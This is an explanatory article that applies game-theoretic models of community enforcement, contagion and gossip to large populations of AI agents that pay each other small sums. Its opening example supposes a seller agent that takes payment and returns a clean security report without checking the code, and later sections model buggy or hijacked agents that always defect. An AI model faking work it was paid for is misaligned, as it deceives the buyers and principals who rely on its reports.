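# Community enforcement and indirect reciprocity in large populations of AI agents

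## What must stop an agent from cheating a partner it will never meet again?

In community enforcement, members of a group punish a cheater even though it cheated someone else. Economists use the idea to explain how traders who seldom deal with the same partner twice can still trust one another. Indirect reciprocity, a term from evolutionary biology, means helping those who have a reputation for helping others. Theorists mostly had villagers, merchants and online sellers in mind, but the same problem of trust now arises among AI agents. These are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out tasks and spend money for a person or organisation, called their principal.

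Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a wallet of digital dollars and leaves it to work. The agent pays another agent a few cents to check its code for security flaws. No person approves the purchase, and the two agents will probably never deal with each other again. The seller could run the check, or it could take the money and send back a clean report without looking at the code.

Small automatic purchases are already common. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of payments through x402, a protocol that programs use to pay for online services. In mid-2025 the Base blockchain had carried only about 1,500 of these payments. By the third quarter of 2026 the running total had passed 138 million, and more than 87% of the payments were for under ten cents. That total greatly overstates trade between strangers. Ling,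 Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced the payments on Base over 280 days and found that about 85% were self-payments, parts of closed loops, or transfers within a cluster of linked wallets. Still, companies are preparing for trade between agents. According to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a market in June 2026 where agents hire and pay each other.

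A cheated buyer has little recourse. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, who work for a payments company, point out in *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) that the basic x402 payment is final once it executes, with no hold that would return the money if the seller fails to deliver. They propose an escrow contract that holds the money until the seller delivers. Escrow would help against a seller that sends nothing, but it would help less against the fake report, because somebody still has to judge whether the check took place. A ten-cent loss is also too small to take to court. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, makes a similar point about eBay, where buyer and seller often meet only once and the law steps in only for the most egregious cases. A seller with a bad rating there can lose its trade with everyone else, and that prospect deters much of the cheating that the law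 does not.

### The games

Game theorists model dealings like these as a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each owe the other a piece of work. Without seeing the other's choice, each either does the work properly (cooperates) or fakes it (defects). The payoffs are as follows, with the row agent's first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −l, 1 + g |
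| Agent defects | 1 + g, −l | 0, 0 |

When two agents cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats instead, it gets 1 + g and its victim gets −l. Both g and l are positive, so an agent gets more by defecting whether its partner cooperates (1 + g rather than 1) or defects (0 rather than −l). Theorists also assume that g is less than 1 + l, so mutual cooperation gives the pair the highest total payoff.

In the code check, only the seller can cheat, because the buyer has already paid. The donation game fits this better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In it, a donor may pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, and the recipient does nothing. If two agents each act as donor to the other at the same time, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual help leaves each with b − c, a lone defector gets b, and its victim gets −c. Dividing these payoffs by b − c sets the payoff from mutual cooperation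 to 1 and makes g and l both equal to c/(b − c). If the benefit is three times the cost, g = l = 0.5.

An agent that cares only about its own payoff will defect if it plays only once. Any reason to cooperate has to come from later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. It can also stand for the chance that the agent is still active next round, as it does in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024). An agent's expected lifespan is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is a hundred rounds if δ is 0.99 and a million if δ is 0.999999.

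In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A sequential equilibrium also requires each agent's strategy to be its best choice after somebody has deviated, given consistent beliefs about what happened, so an agent must be willing to carry out any punishment it threatens.

Now suppose two agents meet every round, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. An agent that cheats gains g once and loses 1 in every later round, losses with a present value of δ/(1 − δ). It therefore gains nothing by cheating as long as g ≤ δ/(1 − δ). If g is 1, this holds when δ is at least one half. The folk theorem generalises this result. When all players see every action and are patient enough, they can sustain (under a mild technical condition) practically any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could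 hold it down to. But permanent defection by everyone is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation instead.

Wolitzky observes that if the whole community sees every action, the patience that cooperation requires need not rise with the number of players. Large groups have trouble cooperating because almost nobody in them sees more than a small part of what happens.

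### When only the victim punishes

The standard model of a large population is random matching. In each round, N agents are randomly paired, and each is equally likely to meet any other. An agent sees only what happens in its own pair. Matching is anonymous if agents cannot identify their partners. Suppose first that they can. Under bilateral punishment, a victim never again cooperates with the agent that cheated it, while everyone else behaves as before.

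The cheater gains g today. In each later round it meets the victim with probability 1/(N − 1), and loses 1 if it does. Summed over all later rounds, with each one discounted, the expected loss is

(δ + δ² + δ³ + …)/(N − 1) = δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)),

and the threat deters only if this is at least g. If δ is the chance of lasting another round, the expression has a simple meaning: it is the number of times the cheater can expect to meet its victim again, provided the victim stays around. (If the victim may drop out too, the number is lower still.)

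When N = 2, this is the condition for a fixed pair. With g = 1, δ must reach 0.999 for a thousand agents and about 0.999999 for a million, which is an expected life of a million rounds. Reducing the temptation to g = 0.1 lowers the required δ for a million agents only to about 0.99999.

Whether an agent is likely to meet the same partner twice depends on (1 − δ)N, the size of the population divided by the expected lifespan. When this is large, the agent's lifespan will probably end first. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) expresses this in calendar time. If agents match once every Δ units of time and discount the future at a rate r, then 1 − δ is roughly rΔ, and a given pair meets about r/((1 − δ)N) times per unit of time. When that rate is high, each pair can deter cheating by itself, as in a separate two-player game, but this fails when N is much larger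 than 1/(1 − δ).

Software agents can trade much faster than people, which makes repeat meetings more likely even in a large population. If a million agents each make one trade a minute, a given pair meets about once every two years. With a discount rate of 5% a year, the expected loss from cheating is still about 10.5, so the victim's threat alone would deter cheating for any g up to that size. This calculation assumes that both agents and the victim's memory last for decades. If each agent instead runs for a day on average, or 1,440 trades, the expected loss is about 0.0014, and almost any temptation outweighs it.

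N is hard to estimate in practice. Ling and colleagues counted 491,587 paying and 116,781 receiving addresses on Base, but one operator can run many wallets, and nobody can tell from the public log who controls a payment. Agents also don't meet at random. The main x402 catalogue advertised 25,163 resources on Base, but these had only 811 distinct recipients, and only 249 of those had ever earned ten dollars or more. A buyer that keeps choosing from a few hundred sellers will meet the same one again. So the victim's own refusal to deal with a cheater again may deter cheating more today than the arithmetic for a million agents implies, at least for services that an agent buys often. This deterrent will weaken if the number of sellers grows.

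### How the others find out

Other agents can deter cheating by also refusing to cooperate with the cheater. If every later partner does so, the cheater loses 1 in each round instead of once in N − 1 rounds, and the condition goes back to g ≤ δ/(1 − δ). For g = 1, the required δ drops from 0.999999 to 0.5. If only a share q of the population refuses from the next round on, the expected loss is qδ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.99 and g = 1, about 1% of the population is enough, or some ten thousand agents in a million.

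*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) develops the idea that an agent who defects against one partner can be sanctioned by others. For this to work, the others must learn of the defection, or at least feel its effects, and they must have a reason to act on it even though the cheater has not harmed them directly. Most of the theory depends on what agents know when they choose, and there are three main possibilities.

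If agents know only their own experience, then in each round an agent learns only whether its partner cooperated or defected, and it can pass this on only through its own behavior. Kandori showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even under these conditions. It does so through contagion, in which one defection sets off others until they spread back to the cheater.

If agents can talk, they can share news about the whole population when they meet, for instance by swapping lists of known cheaters before they deal. Each agent that hears the news can pass it on to its next partners. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that news spread this way can reach everyone, with high probability, within a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the population size, N. If the number of informed agents doubled every round, one informed agent would become more than a million after twenty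 rounds. But agents can also lie about rivals or keep quiet about friends who cheat.

The remaining possibility is that each agent sees a record of its partner, such as a rating, a licence or a list of past dealings. Indirect reciprocity usually works this way, as does eBay. Kandori proved a folk theorem for agents that carry such labels, provided the community updates them systematically. Records matter most where word of mouth is too slow. Wolitzky estimates that this happens under random matching once the population size N exceeds roughly e^(1/(1 − δ)), because an agent is then unlikely to be linked to the cheater by any chain of meetings in time for it to matter. The threshold is very high for long-lived agents, but for agents that last only ten rounds it is about 22,000, which is a small population for software agents.

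### What is different about AI agents

Several features of AI agents fit these models badly. A principal can copy an agent, so the instance that is punished may not be the one that cheated. Many instances run for only a single task, which makes δ very low unless the principal's later agents count as the same player. An agent can easily take a new name, so it may be able to leave a bad record behind. Many agents also run on the same few AI models, so their errors may be correlated in a way that separate people's errors would not be.

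One difference helps the community: agents can leave machine-readable logs for others to search before they deal. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studies ERC-8004, a public system for identifying and rating agents. The paper's data include 669 feedback records on the Base blockchain that carry a reference to an x402 payment.

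## Can agents who recognise nobody deter cheating by letting defection spread?

Searchable logs help only when an agent knows whom it is about to deal with. Kandori's contagion strategy works without names, messages or records. Each agent starts by cooperating and continues until it or one of its partners defects. From then on, it defects against everyone it meets.

Suppose everyone follows this strategy and one agent cheats. In the next round the cheater and its victim both defect, almost certainly against two partners who have seen no defection yet. Those two start defecting a round later, which makes four defectors, then eight, and so on. Nobody knows who started it, and the victims punish whoever they meet next. The cheater suffers because almost everyone it meets eventually defects against it.

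In *Lecture 16*, Pei (2023) presents Kandori's argument that, for any g, l and N, this later loss outweighs the immediate gain of g once δ is high enough, so the contagion strategy is a Nash equilibrium. How high δ has to be depends on how quickly defection spreads.

### The speed of contagion

Let x be the share of agents that already defect. An agent that still cooperates will go on doing so only if it meets another cooperator, which has a probability of about 1 − x. The share of cooperators therefore goes from 1 − x to (1 − x)², and it squares again every round. With one cheater it starts at 1 − 1/N, and after t rounds it is

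(1 − 1/N)^(2^t) ≈ exp(−2^t/N).

In a population of a million, this gives the following figures.

| Rounds since the first defection | Share of agents defecting |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3% |
| 18 | 23% |
| 20 | 65% |
| 21 | 88% |
| 23 | 99.98% |

The number of defectors doubles each round until they start to meet one another. Fifteen rounds after the first defection, the cheater still finds a cooperator 97% of the time, but eight rounds later almost no cooperators are left. If each agent trades once a minute, the collapse takes 23 minutes.

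For a rough estimate of the patience this requires, suppose the cheater keeps defecting, and that all its partners cooperate for T rounds and none do after that. It earns 1 + g in each of the first T rounds and nothing later, which is worth (1 + g)(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that never cheats earns 1 in every round, worth 1/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if (1 + g)(1 − δ^T) is at most 1, or

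δ^T ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 1 and T = 20, δ must be at least 0.966.

In fact, the cheater's partners switch to defection gradually. In round t the cheater meets a cooperator with probability exp(−2^t/N), so its expected payoff is (1 + g) exp(−2^t/N). The discounted sum of these payoffs equals 1/(1 − δ) when δ is 0.965, so the shortcut is accurate enough. That δ corresponds to an expected life of about 29 rounds, compared with the roughly one million rounds the same population needs when only the victim punishes.

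A billion agents need only ten more rounds than a million: about 66% defect after 30 rounds and nearly all after 33. The required δ rises to 0.977, an expected life of 43 rounds. In general T is close to log₂N, and for δ near 1 the condition is roughly

(1 − δ) log₂N ≤ ln(1 + 1/g).

Wolitzky states the limiting result that contagion strategies form a Nash equilibrium whenever (1 − δ) log N tends to zero. Agents must be more patient when the temptation to cheat is larger (with a million agents and g = 10, δ must be about 0.995), but population size matters little unless agents are short-lived. With δ = 0.9 and g = 1, contagion can deter cheating only in populations of up to about a hundred.

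The model keeps the same N agents throughout. If agents leave and are replaced by newcomers who have seen nothing, the number of defectors is multiplied by about 2δ each round, where δ is an agent's chance of staying. At δ = 0.97, turnover hardly slows the spread. When δ is below 0.5, defection dies out, so the threat of it spreading would not deter cheating among agents that mostly handle a single task before leaving.

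### Would a victim punish?

The reasoning so far depends on every victim punishing as the strategy prescribes. Defecting against the next partner gains the victim g immediately, but it also speeds up a collapse of cooperation that will hurt the victim along with everyone else. A patient victim may do better to absorb its loss and keep cooperating. The strategy can still be a Nash equilibrium, because no defection occurs when all agents follow it, but a sequential equilibrium also requires punishing to be in the victim's interest after a defection.

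In a population of a million very patient agents with g = 0.5, the first victim knows of two agents that are due to defect, the cheater and itself, so its next partner will almost certainly cooperate. The following round will have four defectors if the victim defects and three if it cooperates. Cooperating therefore delays the collapse by log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 rounds, during which the victim can earn 1.5 per round by exploiting cooperators. The delay is worth about 0.62, more than the 0.5 that the victim would gain by defecting at once, so it prefers to cooperate for now, which weakens the deterrent to cheating. With g = 1, the delay is worth 0.83 and the immediate gain is 1, so the victim punishes by defecting at once. The problem therefore arises when agents are patient and the temptation to defect is small.

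The victim would also punish if it believed that everyone else had defected in the same round. Wolitzky explains that sequential equilibrium excludes this belief because it requires agents to treat deviations as independent accidents. A victim that sees one defection therefore infers that there is only one defector.

Kandori showed that the contagion strategy is a sequential equilibrium if l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is large enough. A victim that keeps cooperating then risks a heavy loss if its partner is already defecting, but such partners are very rare early on. In the example, the chance of meeting one is about one in a million, so l would have to exceed 120,000 in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 1. Pei makes the same criticism more generally, noting that the required l becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

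Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem by making the punishment milder. In one version, all agents see the same random number at the end of each round. With a small fixed probability, the number triggers an amnesty, and everyone goes back to cooperating regardless of what they have seen. Ellison sets this probability so that an agent that has seen no defection is indifferent between cooperating and starting a contagion.

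A victim then strictly prefers to defect, because its choice affects the timing of the collapse less than the first defector's did. An agent that starts a contagion now instead of one round later brings the collapse forward by a full round. The first victim's next defection brings it forward by only 0.42 rounds, and the effect keeps shrinking as more agents defect. For a million agents with g = 0.5 and δ = 0.999, the chance of an amnesty is about 5% per round. At that rate, about one outbreak in three would last the 20 rounds needed to reach most of the population.

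Ellison's other version needs no shared random number. Agents divide the rounds into separate games, or threads. With 30 threads, rounds 1, 31 and 61 belong to the first, and rounds 2, 32 and 62 to the second. A defection in one thread doesn't affect play in the others. A thread's next round comes 30 rounds later, so an agent with δ = 0.999 weighs it by 0.999^30, or 0.97. For a million agents and g = 0.5, any weight between about 0.95 and 0.99 is high enough to deter cheating and low enough that victims are willing to punish.

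With either device, cooperation is a sequential equilibrium for every g and l if agents are patient enough. Wolitzky considers it debatable whether such strategies are realistic. Software agents could implement them more easily than villagers, since they can read the same clock and the same public random number, but they would still all have to adopt the same scheme.

### When punishing costs the punisher

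In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim always gains immediately by defecting. Many trades don't offer this immediate gain, and contagion is much harder to sustain in them. Economists often use the product-choice game to show why. A seller works carefully or carelessly, and a buyer, who cannot see which, buys either the full service or a cheap basic version. The seller's payoff is listed first.

| | Buyer takes full service | Buyer takes basic version |
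|---|---|---|
| Seller is careful | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Seller is careless | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The seller always earns more by being careless. The buyer wants the full service from a careful seller and the basic version from a careless one. In the only equilibrium of a single round, the seller is careless and the buyer takes the basic version.

Deb and González-Díaz (2019) proved in *Enforcing social norms* that plain contagion fails in this game however patient the agents are. Suppose there are M sellers and M buyers, and one seller cheats in round 1. Its victim must conclude that only this seller cheated. In round 2 the victim meets a careful seller with probability (M − 1)/M, so the full service is worth (2M − 3)/M to it on average and the basic version only (M − 1)/M, or nearly 2 against 1 in a large market. Punishing by taking the basic version would therefore lower the victim's immediate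 payoff. It would also turn another seller careless, which can only hurt the victim later. An amnesty would reduce the later loss but not the immediate one.

Deb and González-Díaz avoid this problem by postponing the punishment. In a long opening phase, which they call trust-building, sellers are careful and buyers take the full service. A buyer that meets a careless seller in this phase keeps taking the full service. In a shorter second phase, all sellers are careless and buyers still take the full service, except that earlier victims now switch permanently to the basic version. After that, sellers are careful and buyers take the full service forever. Any deviation after the opening phase sets off ordinary contagion.

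The delay changes what a victim believes when it is time to punish. Deb and González-Díaz construct beliefs under which anyone who sees a deviation assumes the first one happened in round 1. A seller that cheated in round 1 has already triggered a future collapse, so it may as well stay careless for the rest of the opening phase. If that phase is long enough, the seller will have cheated almost every buyer by the end. Each victim therefore expects most other buyers to punish too, so its own choice barely affects how fast trade breaks down. Punishing also gives the buyer a better immediate payoff, because all sellers are now careless and the buyer gets 0 instead of −1 in the basic version.

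The middle phase also covers the unlikely case in which one buyer meets the careless seller in every opening round and so knows that it is the only victim. The seller doesn't know this and will remain careless in the last phase. Since the collapse will come anyway, the buyer prefers to avoid a long run of bad purchases before then.

With enough agents and enough patience, this scheme gives both sides payoffs arbitrarily close to those they would get if sellers always worked carefully. But it requires far more patience than contagion does in the prisoner's dilemma. A seller needs roughly M ln M rounds to meet all M buyers, or about 6.6 million rounds if M is 500,000, and agents must live much longer than the opening phase. In 6.6 million rounds, any given buyer would meet the cheater about 13 times, so if agents could recognise each other, the victim's own threat to retaliate would be enough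 to deter cheating.

The agents must also all know when the game began, because they use the time elapsed to infer how far defection has spread. Deb and González-Díaz do not resolve what happens when agents join and leave at different times, as software agents do. One advantage of their scheme over Ellison's amnesties is that the same strategies work for every δ above a threshold, so nobody has to tune the punishment to δ.

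*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proved a full folk theorem for this setting. The theorem covers practically any two-player game, including games with unequal payoffs, and allows some pairs to meet more often than others. Agents need no records, messages or shared random numbers.

Contagion punishes the whole community for one agent's defection, but Deb and colleagues give agents individual incentives even though the agents are anonymous. In Wolitzky's illustration, the strategies can assign one agent to defect for a fixed number of rounds while all the others cooperate. If a second agent also defects, the others meet defectors more often than expected, which they can detect statistically.

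Among a million agents, however, an agent meets a lone defector only about once in a million rounds, so it would need a very long time to tell one defector from two. The theorem allows for this by fixing the population first and then making δ as high as necessary, so it does not guarantee that a million agents with realistic lifespans could cooperate this way. It also assumes that every agent responds to incentives. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) showed in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that cooperation becomes impossible in the anonymous prisoner's dilemma when some agents may be committed defectors.

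### Experiments with people

Permanent defection is also an equilibrium in all these models, so whether anonymous groups cooperate in practice is an empirical question. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested Kandori's result in an experiment. They recruited 344 undergraduates for 28 sessions of a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1. After each round the game continued with probability 0.9. Some subjects kept the same partner for a whole game, while others met a random, anonymous member of their group each round. Groups had 14 or 6 members. Duffy and Ochs checked that the contagion strategy is a sequential equilibrium at these payoffs for every even group size from 2 to 30.

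Cooperation rates over all rounds were as follows, for random matching without any information about partners.

| Group size | Same partner throughout | Random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 54.9% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 50.5% | 14.9% |

In the first round, cooperation in the groups of 14 was 48% with fixed partners and 43% with random ones, not a statistically significant difference. The rates diverged as subjects gained experience, and in the second half of the sessions they were 63% and 4.5%. When Duffy and Ochs switched a cooperating group from fixed to random partners, cooperation fell at once and soon approached zero. Under random matching, smaller groups did not cooperate significantly more, although defection would spread back to a cheater sooner in them. Telling subjects what their partner had done in the previous round raised average cooperation to only 17%.

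The computer showed all subjects the random number that decided whether the game would continue, so they could also have used it to coordinate an amnesty, with everyone returning to cooperation. A few tried to restart cooperation at the beginning of each new game, but most of them gave up as the session went on.

Duffy and Ochs found one reason for the failure in three further sessions, where they asked 42 subjects how many of the other 13 group members would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves. Fourteen said they would never cooperate, and the other 28 required eight cooperators on average. When a third of a group will never cooperate, defection is widespread from the first round and conditional cooperators soon stop cooperating. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people do not reach the contagion equilibrium unaided. It is weaker evidence about whether the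 threat of contagion would deter cheating in a group that already cooperated under random matching, because cooperation never became established in the randomly matched groups.

Other experiments had more success. *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) found that anonymous strangers can sustain cooperation, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing partners raise it significantly. Subjects mostly punished selectively, whereas the contagion strategy requires punishing everyone. *Cooperative Strategies in Groups of Strangers* reports on anonymous groups of only four people. Permanent defection after a first defection described the groups' overall behavior well, but it did not describe the behavior of individuals, who differed persistently from one another. Experience did not make them better at coordinating on cooperation.

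Such differences affect how fast and how far defection spreads. Suppose that in a population of a million agents, only a quarter switch to defecting when a partner defects, while the rest cooperate whatever happens. The number of defectors then grows by about a quarter each round instead of doubling, so defection takes about sixty rounds to finish spreading, and it never reaches more than a quarter of the population. A cheater with g = 1 can keep exploiting the other three quarters, earning 1.5 per round on average, compared with 1 from cooperating. Greater patience doesn't deter the cheater, because cheating earns more than cooperating in every round. To deter even a very patient cheater, the share of agents that pass defection on must exceed g/(1 + g), which is half the population when g = 1.

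## What happens when some agents err or always defect?

Contagion strategies work in theory because the models assume that no agent defects by accident. Suppose instead that each of a million agents means to cooperate but fails once in 10,000 actions, perhaps because a connection drops. That makes about 100 accidental defections per round. Under plain contagion, each one sets off more defections, and new errors add to the spread every round. More than half the population is defecting by the 13th round and about 96% by the 15th.

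### Forgiving accidents

Ellison's amnesties help because they end each outbreak of defection. As Wolitzky explains, the expected wait for an amnesty stays finite as δ approaches 1, so each outbreak does limited damage. If errors are also rare enough, agents cooperate in almost every round. But this result assumes a fixed population and an error rate that falls to zero. If the population grows, the result fails when each agent's error rate stays the same, and it doesn't apply even when the total number of errors per round stays the same.

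In the earlier example of a million agents with g = 0.5 and δ = 0.999, there was an amnesty roughly every 20 rounds. For outbreaks to start a thousand rounds apart on average, each agent could err only once in a billion actions. At one error in 10,000, a hundred new outbreaks would begin in the first round after every amnesty. The threat of collapse would then stop deterring anyone, because an agent that defected on purpose in that round would gain 0.5 and lose only about 0.01 by bringing the collapse forward by less than a hundredth of a round.

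Overlooking the usual number of errors and punishing only an excess does not work well in a large community. Suppose agents could count all the defections in a round, and everyone stopped cooperating once the count passed some limit. Errors alone produce an average of 100 defections, with a standard deviation of 10. With a limit of 100, they would end cooperation in nearly half of all rounds, and one deliberate defection would push the count over the limit only 4% of the time. Raising the limit to 150 would almost eliminate false alarms, but a deliberate defection would then push the count over the limit less than once in a million rounds. Wolitzky shows more generally that if actions are noisy and the community rewards or punishes everyone together, cooperation requires 1 − δ to shrink almost exponentially with the population size, N. Even in a group of a thousand, this requires more patience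 than any realistic agent has.

### What tolerance costs

Agents that can see part of each other's history can limit punishment to particular agents. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) analyzes how well this can sustain cooperation when honest work often fails. In the model, the population is effectively infinite, and newcomers replace agents that leave. A job succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate, and always fails otherwise. Each agent sees its partner's record of successes and failures, but the record does not show who was to blame.

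The best strategy they found is a tolerant form of contagion. Everyone starts as a cooperator. After a failed job, the agents involved become permanent defectors with a small probability φ, decided by a random draw that goes on the record. Cooperators cooperate with one another and defect against defectors. A cooperator that meets a defector therefore gets a failure on its own record and may become a defector through no fault of its own.

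Let μ be the share of cooperators. Two cooperators meet with probability μ², which is also the average payoff. A cooperator that cheats another gains g and raises the chance of failure by p, so the threat deters cheating if

δpφμ²/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

The share of cooperators is stable when newcomers replace departing defectors as fast as surviving cooperators turn into defectors:

(1 − δ)(1 − μ) = δμφ(1 − pμ).

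Substituting the smallest φ that deters cheating gives pμ(1 − μ) = g(1 − pμ), and the larger solution is

μ = (1 + g)/2 + √((1 + g)²/4 − g/p).

Cooperation requires g to be below 1 and p to be at least 4g/(1 + g)². These conditions don't depend on the discount factor, so once agents are patient enough for the scheme to work, more patience doesn't help. This is because agents that live longer need a smaller threat to deter them but also face it more often.

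The table compares the resulting average payoff with the best payoff a fixed pair can achieve under the same noise, 1 − g(1 − p)/p. Without noise, both payoffs would be 1.

| Gain from defecting (g) | Community, 1% of honest jobs fail | Fixed pair, 1% fail | Community, 10% fail | Fixed pair, 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| 0.5 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.694 | 0.944 |
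| 0.8 | 0.891 | 0.992 | 0 | 0.911 |

Noise does more harm in a community than between two fixed partners, because a failure can also hurt agents that later meet the ones involved. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities have a comparative advantage in small-stakes dealings. Their conclusion assumes that the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating as stakes grow, and they know of no direct evidence for this. If the assumption holds for software agents, community enforcement suits ten-cent purchases better than large contracts.

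The losses shrink if agents can refuse to deal and a refusal does not count as a failure, because cooperators then no longer pick up failures from defectors. The best average payoff becomes the square of the fixed pair's, which raises the 0.694 in the table to 0.892. The results also depend on the restriction that two partners never both defect when mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium between them and would leave both better off. Without this restriction, communities can do as well as fixed pairs for some values of p and g, but only if two defectors who meet pass up a deal that would benefit both.

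### Agents that never cooperate

An agent with a bug, or one that an attacker has taken over, may defect in every round regardless of incentives. Ellison had warned that a single "crazy" player like this would stop contagion strategies from sustaining cooperation. In 2020 Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a more general result for agents that cannot tell whom they face. If each agent is independently a committed defector with some fixed probability, however small, then as the population grows the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches the payoff from mutual defection. This holds for any discount factor, however patient the agents are.

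In the proof, an ordinary agent starts to imitate a committed defector. Suppose there are a million agents and each has a 1% chance of being a committed defector. The number of committed defectors then averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100, and no exact number has a probability above about 0.4%. If the true number is 10,050 and one ordinary agent also always defects, everyone else experiences what they would have experienced with 10,051 committed defectors. Because neighboring numbers like these are almost equally likely, the imitator changes the probability of any course of events by at most about 0.4 percentage points.

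Even if the other agents used the best possible test for an extra defector, they would treat the imitator almost the same as before. The imitator gains at least the smaller of g and l in every round in which it would otherwise have cooperated, so its original strategy can be optimal only if it hardly ever called for cooperation. When g = l = 1, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound implies that ordinary agents cooperate in at most 1.6% of rounds, with later rounds discounted, and that the average payoff is at most about 0.016.

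This bound depends more on the expected number of committed defectors, m, than on their share of the population. The probability of the most likely number of committed defectors is roughly 1/√(2πm). With m = 1,000, ordinary agents can cooperate in at most 5% of rounds. With m = 100, which is only one in ten thousand agents in a population of a million, they can cooperate in at most 16%. With m = 1, the bound doesn't rule out any level of cooperation.

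Better monitoring doesn't help while agents remain anonymous. The theorem holds even if every agent sees every action in the population, because an agent still cannot treat its partner according to what that partner has done. A complete public log of trades would therefore not sustain cooperation among agents that trade under throwaway names.

The theorem needs the number of committed defectors to be uncertain, with n and n + 1 about equally likely. If everyone knew that there were exactly 10,000, one more would stand out. AI populations might seem to break this condition, because many agents run on the same model. Suppose a million agents run on ten models, with 100,000 agents on each, and a faulty model makes all its agents defect. The number of committed defectors is then always a multiple of 100,000, so a single extra defector is in principle detectable.

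But agents on the same model differ in their instructions, tools and exposure to attack. If each agent on a sound model still has a small independent chance of being a committed defector, the number of defectors is again hard to predict to within one. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that their condition holds when types are independent once some common factor is known, as long as every type remains possible. A shared model is one such factor. The theorem therefore still applies when agents share models, unless those models are the only source of defection.

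The result's assumption about matching may matter more. The proof for the prisoner's dilemma allows some pairs to meet more often than others only if the ratio of the highest to the lowest meeting probability is below √(1 + g), or 1.41 when g = 1. Real agents trade far more unevenly. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) suggests that communities could use uneven matching to escape the result by splitting into smaller groups, though they would give up some gains from trade. A closed group of 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of being a committed defector, has a 37% chance of containing none.

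### Why recognising a partner is not enough

If agents can recognise their partners and each pair meets often, bilateral punishment still works and committed defectors do little harm. When (1 − δ)N is large, however, a cheater will probably never meet its victim again. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2021 that in this case, if each agent is independently a committed defector with a fixed probability and agents learn only what their own partners do, average payoffs again fall towards those of mutual defection.

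Third parties now have to punish cheaters, so they need to find out who cheated. The contagion strategy spreads only the fact that somebody has defected, which is uninformative when some agents always defect. To punish the right agents, the population must track N separate histories, but in each round an agent receives only one bit of information from its partner, which is whether that partner cooperated.

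Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how much the types of N agents can influence what one observer sees. If the observer receives a single bit, the agents have the most influence when a majority vote determines it. Each agent then changes the result with a probability of about 1/√N, which is 0.1% for a million agents. With k bits, the best arrangement is to divide the agents into k groups and hold a vote in each, which raises each agent's influence to about √(k/N). At one bit per round, that is still only about 1% after 100 rounds. A typical agent's conduct can have much effect on what a third party knows only if k is of the same order as N, which takes on the order of N rounds. When (1 − δ)N is large, agents give almost no weight to a punishment that far in the future.

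With g = l = 1, δ = 0.99 and 1% committed defectors, their inequality implies that ordinary agents in a population of a million can cooperate in at most about 23% of rounds. For 100 million agents, the limit is 2.3%. The true maximum may be lower in both cases.

Suppose each agent also receives K bits per round about the population at large, such as the latest actions of K randomly chosen agents. Cooperation still fails if K is too small, specifically when (1 − δ)N/K is large. With random sampling, an agent can expect to be inspected K/((1 − δ)N) times in its lifetime. For a million agents with δ = 0.99, an average of one inspection per lifetime requires checking 10,000 agents every round. According to a near-converse that Wolitzky describes, cooperation is possible in large games where everyone sees the results if the expected number of inspections per agent is large compared with log N.

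Defectors do even more damage in games where the other players cannot exclude them from the benefits of cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, showed that large populations cannot sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some members never contribute, even when the group can reward particular members. Non-contributors still enjoy the good, so they do better than average. Defectors have no such guarantee in the prisoner's dilemma with recognisable partners, because everyone can refuse to cooperate with a known defector.

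Sugaya and Wolitzky left open whether their 2021 theorem extends to ordinary accidents, where every agent occasionally defects by mistake. Accidents at a fixed rate break contagion in a large population, but their proof does not cover this case because it relies on committed defectors behaving the same way in every round.

### How gossip restores cooperation

Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can talk before they act. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's simplest scheme, each agent keeps a blacklist of agents it believes have defected against an ordinary agent. Partners swap lists when they meet, then defect against anyone listed and cooperate with everyone else. News of a defection spreads about as fast as defection does under contagion, but the lists identify the defectors, so the rest of the population goes on cooperating. The scheme works when (1 − δ) log N is small. For a million agents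 with g = 1 and few committed defectors, a δ of about 0.97 would again be enough to deter cheating.

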